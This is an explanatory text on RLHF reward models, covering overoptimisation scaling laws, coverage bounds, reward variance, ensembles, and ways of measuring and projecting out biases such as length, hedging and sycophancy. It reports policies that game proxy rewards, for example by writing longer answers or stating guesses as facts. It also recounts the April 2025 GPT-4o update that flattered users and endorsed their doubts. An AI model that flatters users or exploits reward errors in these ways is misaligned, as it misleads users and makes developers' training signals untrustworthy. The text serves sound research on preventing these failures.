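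To test other preferences, the developer can write two prompts for the same pair of responses, so that each response is the better answer to one of them. For the battery question, one prompt might come from a customer who wants to know what to do, and the other from a researcher writing a review of battery ageing. The reward model passes an item only if it scores the short answer higher for the customer and the detailed one higher for the researcher. A model that always prefers the same response passes no items, and one that guesses passes about a quarter. With 200 items, a score below about 31% is not clearly better than guessing. People should judge the same items, because a low score means little if they also disagree about which response is better. Adding paraphrases shows whether the model still ranks the responses correctly when the wording changes.

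The last test is a short training run with each of the two or three best reward models, starting from the policy that the developer will use. People then compare the trained policy's responses with the original policy's, without knowing which is which. If they don't prefer the trained policy's responses, the reward model has failed, even if it came first on every benchmark.

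## Optimising a policy against the reward

A short training run can go well while a longer one with the same reward model fails. Training shifts the policy towards the responses with the highest scores, including some that the reward model scores too highly. As the policy moves further, these overrated responses can make up more and more of its output.

### How a small error grows

The three responses in the Borda count example, a, b and c, had fitted scores of 0, 0.305 and −1.24, although only 40% of the annotators preferred b to a. If the reference policy writes each of them a third of the time, the exact solution to the RLHF objective gives the trained policy these probabilities:

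| β | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.3% | 35.4% | 30.3% |
| 1 | 37.8% | 51.3% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 95.5% | 0.00002% |

With β = 0.1, the weight of b is exp(0.305/0.1) = 21.1 and the weight of a is exp(0) = 1. The policy therefore gives b with probability 21.1/22.1, or 95.5%, even though most annotators preferred a.

Without c, the fit put a ahead by 0.41, and the same training would have given response a about 98% of the probability. The two fits differ by 0.71 in one score gap and lead to opposite policies. In general, an error of ε in a gap multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(ε/β). At β = 0.1, an error of 0.71 changes the odds by a factor of about 1,200, and an error of 0.1 changes them by a factor of 2.7.

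Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, so the size of the gap makes no difference. With N = 8, the user gets b whenever at least one of the eight draws is b, which happens 96% of the time.

### Gold and proxy rewards

To see when optimisation starts to do harm, a developer needs to know the true quality of the policy's responses at many points during training. Collecting that many human judgements is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. The scores of this "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, defined true quality in the experiment. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against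 each proxy and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold curves well:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (α − γ · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − γ · log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The coefficient α reflects how fast the gold score improves, and γ reflects how fast that improvement diminishes. (Gao and colleagues call the second coefficient β, but here β is the weight of the KL penalty.) They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores.

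Setting the derivative of the gold score to zero gives the best place to stop optimising. For best-of-N, the score peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at log d = α/γ − 1 and returns to its starting level at e ≈ 2.7 times that d.

In practice, over-optimisation is a much greater risk in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N. The KL of best-of-N grows slowly with N, as log N − (N − 1)/N. If the peak is at N = 100, a developer would need about five million samples per prompt to lose the whole gain. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows in proportion to the steps. A run 2.7 times as long as the one that reaches the peak would therefore lose the whole gain. They also warn against comparing the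 two methods by KL, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same progress. The methods look much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores.

Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with half the variance of the gold score. A response that scores 3 above average on the proxy is then, on average, 2 above average in gold. The gain in gold is smaller than the gain in proxy score, but a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as optimisation changes the policy. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

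Larger proxies had smaller γ, so the policy could move further before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely did better than chance. Using four times as much data for one pass substantially improved the gold score, but repeating the same data for four passes did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

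The experiment leaves out the error that arises when human labels differ from what people want, because the gold model's labels were consistent by construction. In the three-response example, every label is honest, but the wrong answer still gets the highest reward. Any overoptimisation caused by this error would add to what these curves show.

### What later experiments changed

Policies trained with DPO can also be over-optimised, even though DPO has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested policies trained directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. Win rates followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. The formula had half the error of a simple quadratic in KL, and correcting for length did not remove the decline in win rates.

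Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain over the starting policy satisfies

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

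where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part limits how selective the policy can be: a budget of K buys roughly a choice of the best from e^K random responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is about σ√(2K) above the mean. The M part limits what the labels can reveal. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and nobody knows anything about the rest.

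The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one allows more optimisation than that information can guide. Each doubling of the data supports 0.69 more nats of KL, so in best-of-N, N can also roughly double. Nobody can measure p for a real dataset, so the formula shows how the budget should grow but not how large it should be.

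To test the effect of the amount of data, Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached. A linear fit in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 95% to 99% of the variance across settings. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises by only 40%, so returns to more data of the same kind diminish very quickly.

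The evidence for that exact form is weaker than the fit suggests. A straight line in log M fit the smallest proxy about equally well. The theory also assumes that labels on one response give no information about another, yet the experiment tested proxies on prompts they had never trained on. Although the curve describes the results, the proxies must have succeeded by generalising, which the theory covers only through the constant p. The team did not use human labels or train a policy with reinforcement learning.

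### When the policy leaves the training data

The bound on reward error in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* has a short derivation. Let e(x, y) be the reward model's error on a response, and let w(x, y) be how much more often that prompt and response occur under the policy than in the reward model's training data. The average error on the policy's responses equals the average of w · e over the training distribution. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its size is at most

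√(average of w²) · √(average of e²) = C · √L

L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution, and C is the coverage coefficient. C is 1 if the policy produces the same mix of prompts and responses as the training data, and it grows as the policy concentrates on what was rare there. (The paper writes it as √(1 + χ²), where χ² is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.)

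In best-of-N sampling, C is roughly √(N/2) if the training responses came from the same policy and no two responses have the same score, because the average of w² is then N²/(2N − 1). For example, a reward model might have a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| N | KL | C | Largest average error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 22.4 | 1.12 |

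At N = 1,000, the bound allows an error larger than the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing, even though the reward model is as accurate as before on its own data.

C is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for responses. If 1% of the labelled prompts are about maths but half of the policy's prompts are, the prompt factor is 5.0, assuming the mix within each group stays the same. Raising the share of maths to 10% of the labelled prompts lowers the factor to 1.7. To get the same improvement by reducing L, a developer would have to cut the mean squared error by a factor of nine. If no labelled prompt is about maths, C is infinite. The response factor depends on the prompt where the policy has moved furthest, so it can be large even when the average KL is small.

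A team planning its data collection should therefore take prompts from the set it will use to train the policy and collect some responses from a recent version of that policy. The paper gives no formula for dividing a labelling budget between the two.

The bound assumes that the training data give some probability to everything the policy can produce, that C is finite, and that L is bounded. It also has one term for the sampling of prompts and responses, and another for the common practice of capping extreme log-probability ratios in the KL penalty. The capping term does not shrink with more data. L is a bigger problem because it measures error against a true reward on an absolute scale. Adding a constant to all scores for one prompt would count as error, although it would change neither the comparisons nor the trained policy. Nobody can compute the bound for a real reward model, and it describes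 a worst case in which the errors are largest on the responses the policy moves towards. This worst case is more likely here than under an ordinary shift in the data, because optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates.

### RLHF in Nemotron-Cascade

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in a series of reinforcement learning stages, beginning with RLHF. They used a 72-billion-parameter scalar reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs. When they added prompts unlike those in the reward model's data, training often became unstable or collapsed, so they took the RLHF prompts from the preference dataset itself.

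They also removed prompts about maths and competitive programming, for which later stages had more reliable checks. In early experiments, keeping the maths prompts lowered performance on AIME25, a set of competition problems, by 2%. The loss is small and comes from a single comparison, but one would expect a loss when a learned score replaces a definite check.

The size of the reward model made a larger difference. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. With the smallest, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, and its score on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality, was much lower once the evaluation controlled for style. With the 72-billion-parameter model, response lengths stayed far more stable and AIME25 accuracy was about 3% higher. These differences would have been hard to predict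 from the two reward models' RewardBench scores of 92.0 and 95.2.

RLHF can make a policy worse at following strict instructions even when the reward model is large. The 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without reasoning gained 20.1 points on ArenaHard after RLHF but lost 20.7 on IFEval, which tests whether responses obey checkable instructions. Wang and colleagues attribute these changes partly to overlap between the RLHF and test prompts, and partly to the reward model giving higher scores to qualities that conflict with strict instructions. A later training stage with a rule-based reward raised the IFEval score above its level before RLHF. Without a test like IFEval, developers might not have noticed the loss.

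### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. The company wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

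OpenAI gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

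OpenAI does not claim that the thumbs signal alone caused the problem, and it says the signal is often useful. It published no experiment that removed only the signal, and it did not give the signal's weight. It also did not report that sycophancy grew with longer training, so the case is evidence more about combining rewards than about the curves Gao and colleagues measured.

The failure of the checks is better documented. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. A thumbs-up, like a preference pair, records approval without the reason for it, and the trial also measured approval. If a reward favours agreement because users approve of it, a test based on the same approval will probably favour agreement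 too. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage it.

### When an accurate reward teaches slowly

A reward can also fail because it hardly changes the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, which means that the responses the current policy writes to a prompt get similar scores. The variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses.

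In the battery question for the research assistant, the detailed answer is better than the short one, and both are better than gibberish. The policy writes the two real answers equally often and almost never writes gibberish.

| Reward model | Detailed | Short | Gibberish | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.91 | 0.90 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.000025 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 of 3 | 0.0625 |

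The policy initially learns to prefer the detailed answer much faster with Q than with P, because Q separates the answers that the policy actually writes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. This minimum time is about 14 times as long for P as for Q. Low variance makes the gradient and higher derivatives of the training objective small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one.

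These results are about training speed. In this example, the reward model that trains the policy faster is also more dangerous, because a policy trained on Q for long enough would learn to produce the gibberish. High variance helps only if the reward model accurately scores the responses that training will reach.

The second proof assumes a policy with a separate adjustable number for every response, and all the proofs assume exact gradients. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters matched the theory. In some of them, training on a proxy with higher variance even led to better performance than training on the true reward.

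Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model can suit one policy and not another. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues got poor policies from accurate reward models whose lineage differed from the policy's. Developers can measure the variance without labels by sampling several responses to each training prompt from the starting policy and calculating the spread of their scores. To compare reward models, they first need to put the scores on a common scale, because multiplying every score by 10 raises the variance a hundredfold without adding information.

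### Comparing the remedies

A stronger KL penalty limits the damage from a wrong score but doesn't correct the score. In the three-response example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 cuts the share of b from 95.5% to 51.3%, which is still higher than the share of a, and raises the share of the worst response from almost nothing to 10.9%. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

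Wang and colleagues found a KL penalty effective when training collapsed early. With their 7-billion-parameter reward model, averaging the loss over whole responses instead of single tokens and squeezing extreme rewards into a fixed range extended the useful part of training from 350 to 950 steps. All the runs in that comparison had the same KL penalty, so the penalty doesn't explain the gain. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model and a different policy, a run without the penalty or these techniques did slightly better on ArenaHard (91.0 against 90.0), and the final recipe has no KL penalty. It seems best to treat the penalty as a safeguard for a weak reward model, and to choose its strength by looking at responses.

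New comparisons of the policy's own responses can correct the ranking itself. At β = 0.1, the trained policy in the example writes b and sometimes a, but practically never c. If annotators compare two different responses from this policy, they almost always compare a with b, and 60% choose a. A reward model fitted to these labels ranks a above b. The labels are expensive to collect from random pairs, because about 91% of those pairs would contain the same response twice. It would be cheaper to select pairs that differ, or to mix in responses from earlier versions of the policy.

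Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. Splitting a distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, gives

k · (d/k) · ( α − γ · log(d/k) ) = d · ( α − γ · log d ) + γ · d · log k

The extra gain is γ · d · log k. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, so the first refresh adds the most. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good on its stage as the original was on the first, and that distances add across stages. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment. The coverage bound also supports refreshing the reward model, because new labels on the policy's responses bring C back towards 1.

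**Ensembles.** Several reward models trained on the same data agree where the labels determine the answer and often differ elsewhere. Combining their scores makes it harder for a policy to exploit any one model's errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles beat single reward models, both for reinforcement learning and for choosing among finished responses. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, which fits later evidence that reward models inherit much from their base model.

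The policies still found errors that all the ensemble members shared. Averaging four models with independent errors halves the typical error, but averaging any number of models leaves a shared error unchanged. b's lead over a is a shared error because it follows from the labels and the Bradley-Terry loss. Every member would have it, so their agreement would look like confidence.

The other drawback of ensembles is the compute they need, since every member must score each response. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a design that needs less compute, lists several ways to reduce this: ensembles that share one network but have separate output layers, ensembles of small add-on modules, and a single reward model made by averaging the parameters of several.

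**Larger reward models.** Gao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that larger reward models withstand more optimisation, in experiments three years apart with very different models. This is the best-supported of the four remedies, and it needs no new labels. However, every training step takes more compute, and a larger model still cannot learn a criterion that the labels leave out, as the drop on IFEval suggests. It would, if anything, fit the Borda ranking of a, b and c more closely.

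A team with a fixed budget could use the largest reward model it can afford to run, draw the policy's prompts from the same source as the labelled prompts, and save the policy at several values of KL divergence from the starting policy. People compare each saved version with the starting policy. If their preference for the saved versions stops rising while the reward still rises, the team should return to the last version that people preferred and spend its remaining labelling budget on pairs of responses from that version.

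## Correcting a known bias and checking that it has not moved

Fresh labels and larger reward models reduce errors whatever their cause, but sometimes a developer already knows the cause. For example, if the policy's answers get longer at every checkpoint while people stop preferring them, the reward model probably overrates length. Correcting that bias may be cheaper than collecting more comparisons.

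The developer first measures the bias using pairs of responses that differ in the suspect feature and as little else as possible. They then change the reward model, or its score, so that the feature counts for less. Finally, they optimise a policy against the corrected reward and check its answers for both the corrected feature and others. Other features need checking because a policy that can no longer gain reward from length may gain it from something that correlates with brevity, such as sounding confident.

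### Measuring with controlled pairs

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five biases in five scalar reward models. Three of the models come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Another is a Llama-based model that Malik and colleagues trained for their work on RewardBench 2. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The team measured length bias on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because a solution can be made longer without changing whether it is correct. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the team kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions more verbosely, which raised their average to 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should score the correct solution above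 the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the longer version.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Malik and colleagues', Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
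| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The DeBERTa model can't tell correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, and it appears to do well only when the correct one is longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias, favouring shorter solutions. Fein and colleagues suspect that the developers of these models overcorrected when they curated their data to remove a preference for long answers. No experiment isolates that cause, and part of the drop may be justified, since a padded solution is worse to read and the rewriting may have introduced mistakes. But a padded correct solution should still score higher than a wrong one.

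On RewardBench 2, the same four models gave higher rewards to longer responses, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. The two results are compatible, because longer responses in a benchmark may also be better. A developer who looked only at the correlation might penalise length in a model that already penalises it on maths. Testing with controlled pairs avoids this mistake, at least for the kind of task the pairs cover.

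**Uncertainty.** Fein and colleagues compared answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" with plain statements of the same answer. On a question that the reward model can judge, they want the scores in this order:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect)

Across four sets of multiple-choice questions, the rate at which the correct answer outscored an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. Hedging a wrong answer also lowered its score, when it should have raised it. On the GSM8K questions, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged wrong answer above the plain one less than 1% of the time, so a policy trained on this reward would learn to state its guesses as facts.

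Accuracy also depended on the correct option's position in a list. On GSM8K, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 7.6 to 27.7 points. When the options appeared in running text, DeBERTa favoured the last one and the newer models generally favoured the first.

**Sycophancy.** The team added a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is 12", to questions that the reward model got right without one. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured agreement in 24% to 63% of cases. The Qwen-based 8B Skywork model had the lowest rate and DeBERTa the highest. DeBERTa's rate is hard to interpret because a model that mostly guesses will often change its answer whenever the prompt changes, and DeBERTa agreed with correct suggestions only 60% of the time. The model from Malik and colleagues is a clearer case of sycophancy, since it agreed with correct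 suggestions 99.6% of the time and with wrong ones 58% of the time.

**Model style.** A reward model may favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. To test this, the team calculated how likely each response was under a language model m, relative to nine others:

s(m) = log P(response given prompt, under m) / number of bytes in the response

familiarity to m = s(m) − median of s over the other nine models

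Across 4,800 responses to real chat prompts, correlations between reward and familiarity (how probable a response is under a given language model) averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value. However, all five reward models favoured responses familiar to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. A simple preference for the base model's own style can't explain this, because the rewards from the 8B Skywork model based on Qwen3 had a correlation of 0.06 with familiarity to its own base model and 0.17 with familiarity to Llama 3.1 8B. Responses that are more probable under Qwen2.5-7B may also be better, so these correlations are weaker evidence of bias than the results from the controlled pairs.

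### Projecting out a direction

In the space of a scalar reward model's hidden state h, many simple properties of a response correspond roughly to a direction. Fein and colleagues find the direction from contrasting examples, such as verbose and concise solutions to the same problems. They subtract the mean hidden state of one group from that of the other:

p = ( mean h of verbose − mean h of concise ) / (length of that difference vector)

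This difference-of-means probe p has length 1. The null-space projection then removes the part of any hidden state that lies along it:

h′ = h − α · (p · h) · p

With α = 1, nothing of h remains along p, and a smaller α removes only a share. If the output layer is linear, so that r = u · h, the corrected reward is

r′ = r − α · (p · h) · (u · p)

Suppose h = (2, 1), u = (1, 0.5) and p = (0.6, 0.8). The original reward, u · h, is 2.5. Since p · h = 2 and u · p = 1, the projection subtracts their product, 2, and the corrected reward is 0.5. If u · p were negative, the same formula would add reward. One probe can therefore correct a model that rewards length too much or too little. To remove several directions, the team first makes them perpendicular so that no component is subtracted twice.

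| Reward model | Length difference before | After | Penalty for hedging before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Malik and colleagues', Llama 3.1 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The length difference shrinks in all five models, though only slightly in the last. DeBERTa no longer favours long solutions, but its accuracy is now 46% to 47% on both versions, since removing a shortcut does not by itself teach a model to judge solutions well.

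The projection almost removes the penalty for hedging and leaves some sensible preference for hedging when the model can't identify the correct answer. Averaged over the four sets of questions, the Llama-based Skywork model originally scored a direct correct answer above a hedged one 98% of the time when it could identify the correct answer, and 94% of the time when it couldn't. After the projection, the rates were 65% and 39%.

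The strength of the projection, α, needs tuning. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues labelled each correct answer with low, medium or high confidence and recorded which label scored highest. They correlated that confidence level with whether the reward model had ranked the correct answer first. For the Qwen-based 8B Skywork model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 and fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For the Llama-based one, it stayed at 0.35 at α = 0.5 but dropped to 0.13 at α = 1. The same direction may therefore carry bias in one model and useful information in another.

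The correction only partly removed position bias. On the GSM8K questions, DeBERTa's spread across positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but the Llama-based Skywork model's spread stayed at about 7.6.

The projection did not reliably correct sycophancy. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, it lowered wrongful agreement in the model from Malik and colleagues from 50% to 36%. But when the model was wrong on its own and the user suggested the right answer, its agreement fell from 83% to 37%. On GSM8K, the same projection raised wrongful agreement from 76% to 89%. The probe contrasts agreement with disagreement, whether or not the user is right, so removing its direction also reduces deference to users who are right. A linear classifier using the hidden states could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of agreement either.

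Fein and colleagues also count model style among the resistant biases, but their evidence for this is thinner. They don't report whether a projection lowers the correlations between reward and familiarity. Removing one direction from the hidden states lowered a linear classifier's score for detecting style from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, where guessing scores 0.5. Much of what the classifier could detect therefore lay along that direction, so it remains unclear whether a projection would help.

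Removing the directions for length, position, uncertainty and stated confidence together lowered the average score on RewardBench 2 by only about a point. The team also generated 64 responses to each of 807 new GSM8K problems and had each reward model pick one for each problem. The length projection raised the average accuracy of the picks from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. On chat prompts from AlpacaEval, it improved the length-adjusted win rate for four of the five models and worsened it for the one from Malik and colleagues. So for a modern reward model, the benefit is much clearer on controlled pairs than in the answers a user would get.

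### Other ways to correct the score

A projection requires the developer to name the bias and write examples of it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this. Their reward model, CausalRM, converts the hidden state into two vectors. The first should hold whatever determines human preference, and the second should hold everything else, such as length or flattery. Only the first feeds the output layer. Training minimises

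preference loss + λ₁ · (information in first vector) + λ₂ · (reconstruction error) + λ₃ · (information in second vector) − λ₄ · (adversary's loss)

The adversary is another output layer trained to predict the labels from the second vector, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail. The reconstruction error measures how closely the two vectors together reproduce the hidden state, and minimising it keeps the network from discarding information. Yang and colleagues trained models on maths and dialogue, and report more accurate reward models, better policies after PPO, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy than with earlier methods.

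The loss uses only preference labels, so in practice "causal" just means "predicts the labels". If longer answers win throughout the data, length predicts the labels, and the adversary pushes it out of the second vector and towards the first. The limit on information in the first vector may still remove weak cues, which could explain the reported improvement. *InfoRM* (2024), an older information-theoretic method, uses the same kind of limit without the second vector and has the same problem. Neither method can separate two features that always occur together in the training pairs.

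New training pairs can separate a response's relevance to the prompt from its length and polish. *RRM* (2025) pairs a prompt's own response with responses written for other prompts, and labels the mismatched responses as losing. A mismatched response can be just as long and polished as the right one, so length and polish predict these labels poorly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method's guarantee depends on an assumed causal graph and on the rule that a response to another prompt always loses. The method also does not address features that make one relevant response better than another.

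Developers can use sparse autoencoders to find directions without writing contrasting examples. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) used them to remove directions while fine-tuning a language model, to steer it away from misaligned behaviour. The same idea could apply to a reward model, though a developer would still have to decide which directions are spurious. With other kinds of reward model, the developer can state in words that length should not count, or restrict the sign of a rubric's weights.

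**Calibration by length.** *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the reward that a response of a given length usually gets, and subtracts it. When Fein and colleagues pooled AlpacaEval responses to all prompts, this cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But within single prompts, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation was now negative for the four newer models. On GSM8K, the calibration lowered the accuracy of one model's picks from 71.5% to 67.9%.

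Subtracting a length trend fitted across prompts can create a bias against length within each prompt. For example, one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words, both with a reward of 1, and another has answers of 500 and 600 words, both with a reward of 3. Length has no effect within either prompt, but the best straight line through all four points rises by 0.47 per 100 words. Subtracting that line makes the pooled correlation between length and reward zero, but it puts the shorter answer to each prompt ahead by 0.47.

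The difference in reward between the two prompts should not have counted, because the reward's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. A developer can remove this difference by subtracting each prompt's average reward and average length before estimating the effect of length.

### A length penalty that raised confidence

Even a correction that works within prompts can move the policy in an unexpected direction. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with rewards from the Llama-based Skywork model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and subtracted a penalty for length:

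corrected reward = reward − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They ran 600 steps with four random seeds for each of λ = 0, 4 and 8.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |
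| Accuracy on MMLU | unchanged | unchanged |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But the policy also became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence was a worse predictor of whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused these changes. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed them.

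Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. A correction removes the reward for one spurious feature, and optimisation then exploits another that is correlated with it. Hedging is probably the link here. A length penalty discourages caveats because they take up tokens, and reward models already score hedged answers lower.

Substitution may not explain the whole result. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. Under pressure to be brief, the policy may also have dropped words that helped it reach the right answer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The team chose the penalty's strength instead of estimating it from a measured bias. On chat prompts, this reward model favours longer answers only mildly, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.13, and on the GSM8K pairs it already penalised longer ones. So the penalty could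 have been too strong as well as aimed at one feature. The result comes from one small policy and one reward model, but it repeated across seeds and the control run is clean.

### The mechanism in two features

The appendix to *Reward Bias Substitution* contains a formula from which one can build a small example. Suppose the reward model's score is

r = 1.0 · length + 0.8 · confidence

Both features have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the starting policy's answers. Their values follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ = −0.5, because longer answers contain more hedges. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(r/β), as in the exact solution to the RLHF objective, gives another normal distribution with the same spread and new averages:

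average length = ( 1.0 + 0.8ρ ) / β

average confidence = ( 1.0ρ + 0.8 ) / β

The developer now removes length from the score, which leaves r = 0.8 · confidence. With β = 1, the averages are:

| Reward used in training | Average length | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Length removed | −0.4 | +0.8 |

The weight on confidence is 0.8 in both rows, yet average confidence rises by half a standard deviation. Longer answers tend to be less confident, so the old reward for length had kept confidence down. For the same reason, rewarding confidence makes the policy's answers shorter than they were before training, even though the corrected score gives length no weight.

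In general, removing a weight of a on length changes average confidence by −ρ · a/β. The change is zero if length and confidence are uncorrelated in the starting policy's answers. Otherwise, it grows as β shrinks. If the correlation is positive, removing the weight on length would lower confidence as well as length.

Real responses contain some correlations of this sort. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Penalising length could therefore encourage sycophancy. In the GRPO runs, however, sycophancy did not change significantly, so such a correlation does not guarantee substitution.

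### Why a fixed test set can't detect substitution

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of a correction by comparing a policy optimised against the original reward with one optimised against the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the target changed.

| True quality | No other spurious feature moves | Another spurious feature moves |
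|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

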